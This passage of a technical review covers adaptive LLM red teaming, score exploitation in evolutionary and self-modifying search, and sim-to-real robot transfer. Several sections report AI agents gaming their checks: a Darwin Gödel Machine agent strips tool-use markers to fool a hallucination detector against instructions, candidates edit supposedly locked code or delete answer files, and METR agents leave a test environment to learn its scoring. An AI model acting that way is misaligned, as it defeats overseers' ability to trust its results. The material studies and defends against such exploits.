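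These measures all compare the wording or meaning of prompts. Two very different prompts may succeed because of the same gap in a model's training, so a diverse set of prompts does not necessarily reveal many different faults. To check whether two groups of prompts exploit the same gap, researchers could repair the model using one group and see whether the other stops working too.

### Attackers that lose variety as they adapt

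Training an attacker only to succeed does not reward it for keeping its attacks varied. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured the loss of variety under reinforcement learning. An attacking model with 14 billion weights and a smaller defending model trained against each other for 12 rounds. In each round, the attacker trained twice, rewarded only for successful attacks, and the defender then learned to refuse some of those attacks.

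The variety of attacks, measured as the average distance between the embeddings of attacks written for the same request, fell to 63%, 61% and 63% of its starting value in three runs. Over the same period, the attacker's first-attempt success rate against the original, untrained defender rose from at most 4% to 85%, 58% and 77%. One family of strategies grew from 14% of successful attacks early in training to 63% at the end.

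Part of the decline may result from attacks getting longer, since longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the three values were 71%, 68% and 72%. Tava also chose when to stop after seeing interim results, and did not use the test requests reserved for a final check. The result nevertheless fits with Shelar and Desell's, although their search was evolutionary and used species to preserve variety.

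This is a problem for repair because the defender learns only from the attacks it encounters. In Tava's runs, the attacker's success rate against the current defender rose from about 4% in the first updates to about 40% in the last ones, even though the defender kept training. The defender's updates were small, using at most 64 successful attacks per round, so a stronger defence might have limited the rise.

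### Do repairs protect against new kinds of attack?

The evidence suggests that training on discovered failures protects well against the same attacks, partly against variations on them and unreliably against new kinds. Go provides the clearest evidence because researchers could train new attackers after each repair and count their wins without relying on a fallible judge. Patching the passing trick did not prevent the cyclic attack, and training on cyclic positions did not prevent the two-stone gift.

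Rainbow Teaming's repair looks more successful, but its test was easier. The repeated search covered the same categories and styles as the first, so it tested new prompts of known kinds. A harder test would attack with styles left out of the repair, or use whole conversations instead of single prompts.

The TAP attack, published before both models, succeeded on 51.6% of requests with GPT-4o and 8.8% with the newer GPT-5.4. EvoFlint, which evolves new plans for each model, fell from 98.7% to 59.7%. GPT-5.4 is more robust to both attacks, but TAP's success rate fell by a much larger proportion. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.4 on prompts like TAP's, or such prompts may be easier to recognise, but the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

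*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in more recent models. In campaigns of 50,000 attempts, attacks that only disguised a request succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, while attacks that adapted to the model succeeded far more often. Robustness also didn't improve with each release. The overall success rate of attacks fell from 5.76% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.72% for Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% for Fable 5.1.

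Part of that increase came from Fable 5.1 refusing less often. It answered 76.4% of the adversarial prompts, compared with 56.1% for Fable 5. Among answered prompts, TAP's success rates were fairly close, at 12.1% and 9.7%. But the success rate of simple one-message persuasion rose from 0.42% to 7.63%, which refusals did not explain. A repair can thus disappear in a later version, so testers have to repeat old attacks as well as look for new ones.

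Tseng and colleagues still think full protection may be possible in Go. Defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, so a program might become robust if it trained on a large enough variety of attacks. Producing those attacks is harder. In their nine-round experiment, the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the defence. Searches that use less computing power would help, provided they keep finding different attacks. A defence could also keep learning during use and respond while an attacker is still experimenting.

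Greater capability may help too. The FAR.AI essay notes that many vulnerabilities result from incompetence and that training on more data often makes image classifiers more robust. But KataGo was already superhuman when the attackers beat it, so capability alone isn't enough. In 2023 the essay put the chance of solving adversarial robustness before AI transforms society at 20%, and the chance that nobody ever solves it at 35%. These estimates are subjective, and "solved" means only that attackers cannot in practice cause a catastrophe, so smaller failures could remain.

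## When the search exploits the simulator or the score

An attacker that evolves against an automated judge may exploit the judge's mistakes, and the same can happen wherever a program computes the score. Selection acts only on the measured score, which is the candidate's true quality plus any measurement error. Some errors are random, such as an easy patch of ground during the test. Others come from bugs or loopholes and raise the score every time. A strong search will select candidates that benefit from both kinds of error.

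### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose a search tests controllers for the robot dog. Their true average distances vary around 10 metres with a standard deviation s of 1 metre. Each controller gets only a few trials, so its measured distance has a random error with a standard deviation e of 2 metres. The controller with the best measurement is probably better than average, but it has probably also been lucky. If both quantities follow normal distributions, the winner's measured distance is too high by an average of

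κ · e² / √(s² + e²)

where κ is the average highest value among K random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 3.24 for 1,000.

| Candidates | Winner's measured distance (m) | Winner's true distance (m) | Overstatement (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.3 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 14.0 | 10.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 17.2 | 11.4 | 5.8 |

A larger search finds a better controller, but four fifths of the apparent gain is luck. Running four times as many trials per candidate reduces the measurement error to 1 metre. The best of 16 candidates then scores 12.5 metres but actually walks about 11.3. That is nearly as far as the winner of 1,000 walks, and it takes about a sixteenth of the trials to find.

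Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final version's score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 separate questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

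After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements. Having so few makes the problem worse, because the search accepts a harmful change only when error in the comparison makes it look helpful. Suppose a change reduces the robot's distance by 2 metres and the comparison has a standard error of 2 metres. The change will look like an improvement 16% of the time, and will then seem to add about a metre on average.

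Hu and Tang recommend scoring the first and last versions on questions not used in selection. This makes the reported gain more accurate but does not improve the system itself. With 64 such questions, the reported gain was right on average, though individual estimates were off by about 6 points. They also tried stricter rules for accepting a change, but over whole runs these did no better than keeping whichever version scored higher.

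### How a loophole takes over

Fresh trials can expose a controller that scored well by luck, but not one that exploits a bug, because the bug gives it the same high score again. A large search can find even a bug that is very hard to trigger. If one random change in 100,000 triggers it, a search with a million trials will trigger it about ten times. In the simple algorithm from the first section, the best 20 of 100 controllers survive and each gets four altered copies. If the copies keep the exploit, one such controller becomes 5 in the next generation and 25 in the one after, enough to fill all 20 surviving places.

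In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) point out that a loophole is often simpler to evolve than the behaviour researchers want. They chose 32 first-hand stories of surprising results from 90 submissions. Because they picked the most striking ones, the collection shows what kinds of exploit occur but not how often.

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that brakes an aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums that slow the cable down. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Feldt found no fault in the evolutionary algorithm, then suspected the simulator. The evolved programs produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero, like an old car's odometer.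 The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot and gave a perfect score.

In another case the physics was correct but the goal was badly specified. Krcah wanted simulated creatures that could jump, and scored them by the greatest height of their centre of gravity. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. Krcah then changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, and some scores rose nearly tenfold. Watching the high-scoring creatures showed that they had a heavy head on a long thin pole. They toppled head first instead of jumping, which swung the foot of the pole up into the air.

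The scoring program can also be faulty. GenProg repairs software by evolving changes to its code. In one experiment, it scored each candidate by comparing the candidate's output with the correct output stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly got perfect scores, but the researchers read the code and found that it was still broken. One candidate had deleted the files with the correct answers, and because the scorer gave full marks when it had nothing to compare, the other candidates' scores rose too. In a separate test on a faulty sorting program, GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which the tests accepted as sorted.

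Some surprises are valid solutions. Cully and colleagues built an archive for their six-legged robot that included a cell for gaits in which no foot touches the ground. They assumed it would stay empty, but MAP-Elites filled it. A video showed the simulated robot flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows. This gait breaks no rule and might help a robot with several damaged feet. However, the real robot's camera measured speed poorly when the robot was upside down.

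Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving networks to move a simulated robot arm to a target when they noticed that the search was taking five times as long as before. The networks still got the arm to the target, but they did it by slowly turning the elbow away and then whipping it back, so that the whole arm swung round. This odd movement revealed that a change to the simulator had accidentally disabled the main motor.

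### Learned simulators and learned opponents

A simulator that is a neural network has errors that nobody wrote and are harder to find. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection, describes how Ha and Schmidhuber trained a network to imitate the video game Doom, then used an evolution strategy to train a small controller inside the imitation. In some runs, the controller moved in a way that stopped the monsters from ever shooting fireballs, which is impossible in the real game. A learned model is accurate only in situations similar to its training data, and a search for high scores can lead the controller into other situations. The surrogates used in failure search have the same weakness.

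Dharna and colleagues also report an unsuccessful experiment with PAIRED, which estimates regret from the difference between two agents' scores. Dennis and colleagues let the designer network change the resistance of a robot's joints during a run. The designer apparently applied stronger forces to the protagonist and made the task easier for the antagonist, which widened the gap between their scores without revealing any real weakness in the protagonist. PAIRED uses reinforcement learning, so the problem isn't specific to evolution. The researchers never fully established how the designer could tell the two agents apart.

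### Lehman's five research problems

While evolution runs in a simulator, an exploit mostly wastes time. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, asks what would have to change before evolved systems could work safely around people. Lehman applies five problems from an earlier AI safety paper by Amodei and colleagues to an evolved robot that cleans an office.

| Problem | Example | Progress since 2019 |
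|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The robot breaks a vase on its way to a mess, and the score ignores the vase | Little |
| Reward hacking | The score counts messes cleaned, so the robot makes new ones | Better detection, but no general solution |
| Scalable oversight | Careful checks of the carpet are too expensive to use on every candidate | Partial |
| Safe exploration | The robot has to break a vase before it learns to avoid vases | Mostly avoided by training in simulation |
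| Distributional shift | The robot meets an office unlike any in its training | Considerable, within what simulators can represent |

Researchers have made the most progress on distributional shift. Lehman suggested using quality-diversity search to find varied situations in which a trained system fails, and Samvelyan and colleagues have since done this for football and language models. Most of the regret-based training methods also date from after 2019.

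Lehman hoped for ways to oversee systems by combining a few judgements that take a lot of effort with many that take little. Surrogates and language-model judges now do this, though a search can exploit their mistakes.

The other problems remain largely open. Lehman observed that research simulators usually contain nothing a robot could damage, so there are no side effects to avoid. Dynasto's two-car highway still has this limitation. Training in simulation also does not make exploration on hardware safe, since a damaged robot still has to try new gaits there.

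### When language models write the variants

A language model can edit programs using much more information about the task than random mutation uses, so its edits might be expected to serve the goal behind the score. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea with a system that modifies itself. The system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write software. The agent edits its own code, and the system tests each new version, adds working ones to an archive, and picks the next parents from that archive. After 80 versions, the best agent solved 50% of a set of programming problems, compared with 20% for the first.

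In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in the agents' behaviour. With very long inputs, the language model sometimes wrote out a command and its result as plain text without running anything, and might then report that all tests had passed. To detect this, they had the agent's code add special markers to its log whenever it really used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. An agent scored up to 1 for avoiding such imitations and up to 2 if it also used real tools in every call, averaged over three tasks.

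The 96th agent scored 1.67 with genuine countermeasures, such as deleting invented results. The 114th scored a perfect 2.0 after only two rounds of changes in its lineage. It had removed the markers from the log, despite an instruction not to change them, so the detector found nothing even though the agent still had the original fault.

Later systems have had similar problems:

- Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, used language models to evolve programs that schedule 300 transactions. The best one scored about five times as high as the best program the model wrote without evolution. It had scheduled only 3 of the 300. When they counted only complete schedules, the advantage fell from 5.06 times to 1.02.
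- In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), the evolved programs had to choose which entries to keep in a language model's limited working memory. Two of them simply kept everything, because the scorer never checked the limit.
- In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a user of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, describes a candidate that created a new kind of list and redefined what its "length" meant.

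Oved and colleagues found the scheduling exploit in the winners of only 3 of 120 runs. But researchers usually report the best result from many runs, so one exploit was enough to determine the headline figure. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit. When the team repeated the experiment with a different language model, none of the 118 winners they checked used it. The choice of model therefore matters, although a single rerun can't show that the second model is generally safer.

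METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes AI agents that left a test environment, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Here too, the agents pursued the score instead of the task, although this was not evolutionary search.

### How well the remedies work

"Hidden tests" can mean hidden scoring code or test cases kept out of the search. Zhang and colleagues hid the scoring code. They report that exploits were more frequent when agents could see the detector, but give no rates, and the 114th agent got round the detector even though it was hidden. Keeping test cases out of the search exposes luck and over-fitting, but not a loophole that also exists in those cases. For example, the 114th agent would presumably also have scored 2.0 on three new tasks with the same detector.

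Testing on a different benchmark with its own scoring is a stronger check. The best agent from the main run scored 28.9% on a second set of programming problems not used in its evolution, compared with 14.2% for the first agent, so at least part of the improvement was real.

The candidates must also be unable to distinguish a test from normal operation. In one story that Lehman and colleagues collected, Charles Ofria tried to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster by measuring every mutant in a separate test environment and removing any that were faster than their parents. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and programs had evolved that stopped copying when they received them. Randomising the inputs helped only partly, because programs then evolved that used their faster method only some of the time and so passed the test by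 chance. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the normal environment.

Another remedy is to run the winner in a second simulator. An exploit like the one in Feldt's experiment depends on a bug in one program, so it should usually fail in a simulator written by different people. Running the winner again in the same simulator is much less useful. In one of Oved and colleagues' tasks, programs had to plan inexpensive data transfers, and the simulator took the prices from the submitted plan instead of the original network. Some plans understated their prices. Repeating the run gave the same false cost, and only a comparison with the original network revealed the error.

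Two simulators can also share a mistake, such as treating all ground as rigid. Testing on hardware avoids such errors but has its own loopholes, as Thompson's temperature-sensitive circuit showed. In a later experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, Bird and Layzell tried to evolve a circuit that produces a steady 25-kilohertz signal. The winning circuit had a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its signal was unstable. The circuit was acting as a radio receiver and amplifying signals from nearby computers. These signals looked steady during the two milliseconds in which the scorer measured them.

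People caught most of the exploits described here by inspection, and Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to watch their simulated solutions regularly. But in nearly every case, people looked because something seemed implausible, such as a perfect score or a tenfold jump. An exploit with a small benefit is easier to miss. One of the false transfer plans raised evolution's advantage over sampling from 1.05 times to only 1.08, which looks believable.

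People also can't inspect every candidate in a large search. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), a second AI agent reads the code of each candidate that passes evaluation and bars suspected exploits from becoming parents. This stops a detected exploit from spreading. If only the final winner is inspected, the exploit may already have spread through the whole population. The second agent can make mistakes, though, and selection will favour any exploit it misses. AlphaEvolve's developers use a language model to look for common loopholes before a search begins. The model found many, but according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, new exploits still often appeared during the search.

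Finally, engineers can limit how far a candidate strays from a known design. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports that exploits were much more frequent, and subtler, when a language model could rewrite a whole file than when it could make only small edits. In one example, a candidate meant to balance the load in a model with many sub-networks achieved an excellent balance by giving 97% of them no weight.

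A program has to enforce such limits. The Darwin Gödel Machine's instruction to leave the markers alone had no effect, and in the memory experiment a later candidate changed code that was supposed to be locked, because the software did not enforce the lock. *Progress over Points* (2025) describes a safer arrangement, in which the evaluator resets the important settings and data just before each test, overriding any changes to them. Some candidates still exploited the score by changing other parts of the program.

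Tight limits also exclude good solutions that nobody expected. A rule that ends each run when the robot's body drops too low would have prevented the elbow-walking gait. It makes sense to reject any force that would break the cable in a braking system, but when an archive has to help with unknown damage, strict rules about how a robot may walk could remove the gait it later needs.

### Exploits as bug reports

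Each exploit also shows engineers where their simulator or scorer is wrong. Cheney and colleagues evolved simulated soft robots made of small cells. Their simulator saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced tiny robots whose lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed the cells back out, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The researchers raised the minimum robot size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator calculated its time steps.

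Such bugs can go unnoticed for a long time. An evolution strategy playing the 1980s arcade game Q\*bert found a sequence of moves that made the platforms blink and the score rise rapidly. It scored nearly a million points, compared with a previous record of about 24,000 for such programs. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug.

Repairs may take several rounds. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their model, but the next search exploited another error, and they ended the collaboration. Feldt instead responded to the aircraft brakes case by proposing that evolution be used deliberately to test software. According to Lehman and colleagues, this early work helped establish the field of search-based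 software engineering.

An ordinary search for high scores finds only the bugs that raise the score. If a simulator wrongly makes a robot slip on dry concrete, selection favours controllers that avoid the affected movements, and the engineers may never learn of the error. To find such bugs too, they could run each controller in two simulators and use the difference between the scores as the fitness.

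## Moving controllers from simulation to hardware

A controller can score well in two simulators and still fail on the robot, because both may leave out the same thing. In 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned that programs that work on simulated robots would almost certainly fail completely on real ones. Three years later, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey quoted this warning in *Noise and The Reality Gap* and showed that some evolved controllers do work on a real robot. Researchers have since tried several ways to cross the reality gap between simulation and the physical world.

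### Where simulators and robots differ

For legged robots, much of the gap between simulation and reality comes from contact with the ground. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux explain in *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) that simulators model slipping poorly, so a gait that relies on a foot sliding in a particular way will turn out differently on a real floor. Unstable gaits are affected most because they are more sensitive to small errors. Contact causes problems for wheeled robots too. In *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (2021), Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues tested groups of 20 small robots that slid past each other and along the walls in simulation but often got stuck in reality.

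A real motor takes time to respond and a camera image takes time to process, whereas a simulator can carry out a command at once and give the controller the exact shape of the ground ahead. *No More Blind Spots* (2025) allowed for delays of up to 3 milliseconds in its two-legged robot's motors and 100 milliseconds in its perception. At 1.5 metres per second, a robot moves 15 centimetres in 100 milliseconds, which is enough to miss the edge of a step.

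Real sensor readings also fluctuate, and two robots of the same model are never quite identical. In Hasselmann and colleagues' simulator, all 20 robots drove in neat circles, while some of the real ones followed squashed, irregular paths. These differences grow as motors weaken and joints loosen with wear. Finally, the simulator may omit an effect, such as the loose ground that slowed Mishra and colleagues' robot, or the fencing wire.

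### How the best controller in simulation can come last on the robot

Mouret and colleagues measured the gap between simulation and hardware on a four-legged robot with eight motors. Only two numbers defined each gait, and a gait's fitness was the distance the robot covered in ten seconds. Over ten runs, the best gaits evolved in simulation covered an average of 1,294 millimetres there. On the real robot, the same gaits averaged 411 millimetres, with a standard deviation of 425, so the results varied widely from one gait to the next.

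With only two numbers to vary, the researchers could map nearly every possible gait by running 5,500 trials on the real robot and 5,500 in the simulator. The simulated map had four main peaks, but the real one seemed to have only one, and one group of gaits with high simulated scores did very badly on the real robot. Many other gaits covered more than 900 millimetres in both, about as far as hand-tuned ones. A search based only on simulated scores would not favour these gaits over ones that worked only in simulation.

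Here is a made-up example with three gaits:

| Gait | Distance in simulation (m) | Distance on the robot (m) | Difference (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hop | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Fast trot | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Slow trot | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

Evolution in the simulator selects the hop, which performs worst on the robot. As with the loopholes in the last section, selection favours whatever benefits from the simulator's errors, but here the errors are ordinary inaccuracies rather than bugs that someone could fix.

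### Adding realistic noise

Jakobi and colleagues tried to remove this benefit by adding noise. They used the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 centimetres across, and fitted a simulator to careful measurements of its motors and sensors. They evolved small neural networks for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving towards a lamp. The simulated sensors and motors had either no random noise, as much as the researchers had measured on the robot, or twice as much. Five evolutionary runs for each combination of task and noise level produced 30 controllers. The researchers loaded these onto the real robot and scored each out of 10 for how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

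| Noise in the simulator | Match when avoiding obstacles | Match when seeking light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

Two of the failures show why the amount of noise matters. One controller that evolved without noise drove round the simulated room forever by turning exactly ninety degrees each time. The real robot's turns were never exact, so it drifted off this path, and because the network ignored the sensors on one side, it hit obstacles. A light-seeking controller that evolved with double noise relied on that noise to move. When it faced the lamp directly, both light sensors read just below the level that would drive the wheels forward. In the simulator, noise pushed both readings over that level often enough to keep the robot moving. The real sensors were steadier, so the robot mostly jittered from side to side.

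Over both tasks, controllers at the measured noise level scored about two points better than those at either alternative. Chance would not usually produce a difference that large with ten controllers per level, but the scores are subjective.

The researchers also wanted to test whether adding more noise than they had measured would hide the simulator's remaining errors in an "envelope of noise". They call the support for this idea inconclusive, and their results with double noise are evidence against simply adding more. Jakobi later had some success with the envelope-of-noise approach on a legged robot. But Mouret and colleagues object that Jakobi gave no general method for choosing what to make noisy, so engineers have to find out by trial and error, especially for walking.

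### Selecting for predicted transfer

The transferability approach of Mouret and colleagues estimates where the simulator is unreliable. It runs a few candidate controllers on the real robot, measures how far each one's path differs from its simulated path, and uses these measurements to predict the difference for every other candidate. The evolutionary search then has two objectives, to maximize the distance travelled in simulation and to minimize the predicted difference.

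For the prediction they use a weighted average, in which tested gaits that behave similarly count more. In its usual form, the predicted difference for gait x is

ĝ(x) = Σ (gᵢ / dᵢ²) / Σ (1 / dᵢ²)

where gᵢ is the measured difference for tested gait i, and dᵢ is how far x's simulated behaviour is from that of gait i. Suppose the robot has tried the hop and the fast trot from the table, with differences of 1.0 and 0.2 metres. A new gait lies at distance 1 from the hop and 2 from the trot. Its predicted difference is (1.0 + 0.05) / 1.25 = 0.84 metres, so the search will avoid it unless a later trial changes the prediction.

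In the experiment, the researchers described each gait's behaviour with three numbers from the simulator: the distance covered, the average height of the robot's centre and its final heading. NSGA-II, an algorithm that searches for good trade-offs between objectives, evolved 40 gaits for 200 generations. Every 20 generations, the robot performed the gait that differed most from the others. At the end, the researchers chose the gait with the longest simulated distance among those whose predicted transfer was good enough.

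With only about ten trials on the robot, this method produced gaits that covered nearly the same distance in simulation and in reality. These gaits also carried the real robot further than those from any of the alternatives, which included evolving gaits directly on the robot with 20 trials and improving the best simulated gait with ten further adjustments on the robot.

Another alternative used the real trials to predict how far each gait would carry the robot. This beat evolution in simulation alone but was no better than evolving directly on the robot. Mouret and colleagues argue that predicting where the simulator fails is easier than predicting distance. A simple rule such as "very fast leg movements don't transfer" may be enough to predict the failures, while predicting distance amounts to learning a new simulator from ten examples.

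The method gives up some performance by rejecting gaits that the simulator models badly, including any that would have worked well on the robot. It found neither the best possible gait in simulation nor the best in reality, each of which covered about 1,500 millimetres. The experiment was also an easy case, with two numbers to choose and many good gaits to find.

### Letting the robot correct its simulator

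Real trials can also improve the simulator. In 2006 researchers at Cornell University built a four-legged robot with eight motors that started with no information about how its parts fitted together. It made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. A program then used stochastic optimisation, a close relative of evolutionary search, to build 15 candidate models of the robot that reproduced this tilt. Next, the program searched for a movement for which the models' predictions differed as much as possible, and the robot performed it. After 16 rounds, the program used the most accurate model as a simulator to search for a way to walk.

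Choosing movements on which the models disagree is efficient because a movement for which they all predict the same tilt cannot show which one is wrong. The researchers compared this method with two versions that used random movements, running each 30 times. The program found the correct layout of the body in 13 runs, against 7 and 8 for the random versions, though that difference could be due to chance. The advantage was clearer after they removed the lower part of a leg. The program's estimate of the remaining length was wrong by 2.2 centimetres on average, against 4.6 and 5.6 for the random versions. The robot then used the corrected model to find a new gait.

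The gaits moved the robot forward, though not exactly as far as the models predicted, and the researchers suspected friction. Unlike Cully and colleagues' six-legged robot, which only looked for a stored gait that still worked, this robot had to work out what had changed. Its program could do so because the researchers had given it the right kind of change to consider, which was to keep the body's layout fixed after damage and vary only the limb lengths. Mouret and colleagues make a similar objection to automatic simulator repair in general, since a program that adjusts rigid parts is unlikely to discover fluid dynamics.

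### Limiting what the controller can do

All these methods leave the controller free to exploit remaining errors. *AutoMoDe* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2012) restricts the controller instead. It builds the software for a robot swarm from ready-made modules, using an optimisation algorithm to choose them, connect them and adjust their settings. The result is a probabilistic state machine, a set of simple behaviours with rules for switching between them. A typical program might be "explore until the floor is black, then stop, and with a small probability in each time step start exploring again".

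Limiting the robots to a few behaviours is meant to prevent over-fitting to the simulator. They can explore, stop, and move towards or away from light or their neighbours. An optimiser therefore cannot produce a behaviour that depends on sliding along a simulated wall in a precise way.

Hasselmann and colleagues ran the most thorough test, comparing Chocolate, a later version of AutoMoDe, with nine methods for evolving neural networks. These included NEAT and the very simple EvoStick, which works much like the algorithm in the first section. Each method designed ten controllers for each of five tasks, such as gathering on a black patch or making round trips between two areas, and used 200,000 simulated runs to design each controller. For comparison, the researchers included a random walk, in which each robot drives straight until it meets an obstacle and then turns by a random amount.

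In simulation, all the evolved networks clearly beat the random walk, and some beat Chocolate. On the real robots, they did only slightly better than the random walk, and all did significantly worse than Chocolate, whose performance fell much less. The small differences among the evolutionary methods in simulation also disappeared, so the more advanced algorithms had no practical advantage over EvoStick.

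The random walk performed about the same in simulation and on hardware. Since nobody had optimised it in the simulator, this suggests that the simulator was reasonably accurate and that the evolved networks had over-fitted to its remaining errors. They did so even though every method used random noise and varied starting positions. EvoStick's network had only 50 weights, so over-fitting to a simulator does not require a large network.

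Francesca and colleagues also trained EvoStick's type of network with AutoMoDe's optimisation algorithm, and it did no better than with evolution, so a different optimiser doesn't explain AutoMoDe's advantage. People wrote AutoMoDe's modules for this robot, so the modules contain knowledge about what works on it, which may also help. The comparison cannot separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of having fewer options.

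Human designers also benefited from being restricted to modules. *AutoMoDe-Chocolate* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2015) compared automatic methods with human experts on five tasks, using 350 runs with 20 real robots. The original AutoMoDe beat experts who could write any program they liked but lost to experts who had to use its modules. Chocolate, which has a better optimiser, beat both groups of experts. The experts who defined the tasks did not know which methods would take part, so they could not have favoured one.

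Restriction also limits a swarm to what its modules allow, and it isn't always necessary. *Unleashing the potential of evolutionary swarm robotics* (2016) reports that controllers evolved in simulation worked on a real swarm of floating robots outside the laboratory. Vega, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Simulate Less, Expect More* that when a real trial fails, engineers should first check whether they need a better simulator, since very simple ones are enough to design some swarms.

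### Domain randomisation

The most common remedy today is domain randomisation, which trains the controller with random values of θ. It extends Jakobi's idea from fluctuating sensor readings to lasting properties of the robot and its surroundings, such as weight or friction. If the controller works across a wide range of simulated robots, the real robot may fall within that range.

*CTBC* (2025) gives a typical list of simulated variations for a two-legged robot on wheels that climbs obstacles without a camera. Friction ranges from 0.2 to 1.6, tyre bounce from none to perfect, payload from 0.5 kilograms below normal to 2 kilograms above, and motor strength from 80% to 120%. Commands arrive up to 20 milliseconds late, and the robot gets a push every 8 seconds. The designers made the friction and bounce ranges very wide because their simulator simplifies contact.

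Designers of robots that rely on cameras vary the simulated images used in training. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a survey, describes a 2017 object detector trained only on simulated images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. It located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres, which was accurate enough for a robot to grasp them. The settings that matter most depend on the task. *VLK* (2026) tested a humanoid that uses a camera to walk, in a simulated laboratory with changing lighting and camera positions. It succeeded in 41% of trials when trained without randomisation, 48% with random camera positions, 87% with random lighting, and 90% with both. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested robot arms at a table and found that camera position and table height mattered most, while randomising lighting alone brought only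 modest gains. Randomising everything together again worked best, both in simulation and on the real arm.

Automatic domain randomisation starts with narrow ranges and widens them as the controller improves, so nobody has to choose the final ranges in advance. For example, training might begin with friction fixed at 1.0, vary it between 0.9 and 1.1 once the controller copes, and then keep widening the range. This creates a curriculum, as POET did with its obstacle courses. OpenAI used the method in 2019 to train a controller for a robot hand that handled a real Rubik's Cube.

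But the ranges grow according to success in simulation, which doesn't show which settings match the real robot. The survey describes two methods that use real data for this. SimOpt adjusts the distribution of θ until simulated movements match recorded real ones, and BayRn adjusts it according to how well the resulting controllers score on the robot. None of these methods, including automatic widening, adds a setting that the simulator lacks.

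### The cost of randomising too widely

A controller trained to work across a range of conditions may have to be more cautious than the real conditions require. Suppose a robot slips if its speed in metres per second exceeds five times the floor's coefficient of friction. The controller can't sense friction, so it has to choose one speed that is safe across its whole training range. The real floor has a coefficient of 0.6, which allows up to 3.0 metres per second.

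| Friction in training | Chosen speed (m/s) | Result on the real floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 only | 4.0 | Slips |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 2.5 | Walks at 83% of the possible speed |
| 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.5 | Walks at 17% of the possible speed |

Training for the average score instead of the worst case would reduce this effect, because the controller could still score well despite some falls on the slipperiest floors. A controller with a memory could avoid much of it by estimating the friction from its first few steps and then speeding up. LocoFormer and the health estimates of Zhang and colleagues, both described earlier, use recent movements in this way.

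*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three sets of ranges for a humanoid that had to follow commanded speeds. Its typical error in forward speed was 0.35 metres per second after training with narrow ranges, 0.20 with medium ones and 0.27 with wide ones. The ranges made little difference to sideways speed or turning. In this case, narrow ranges hurt accuracy more than wide ones did, but a width that wasn't tested could work better than all three.

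*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the robot as accurately as practical first and randomising only what remains uncertain. In the example, an engineer who measured the floor's friction as 0.6, give or take 0.05, could train the controller on values between 0.55 and 0.65, and the robot could walk at 2.75 metres per second. Similarly, the survey reports that randomisation alone was not enough for four-legged robots, and that transfer worked only after researchers built a better model of the motors.

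*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports that randomising the motors' control settings brought no clear benefit and did not raise success rates on the real robot.

### Current results, and what became of evolution

Recent controllers transfer to hardware, as real-world tests of Wu and colleagues' Go2 and Mishra and colleagues' Go1 showed, though the Go1 did worse on loose ground. The performance lost in transfer is harder to judge, because many published figures don't compare the same controller on matching tasks in simulation and on hardware. For example, *VLK*'s success rates all come from a simulator, although the paper presents them as evidence that randomisation matters for transfer and shows the humanoid operating under different real lighting.

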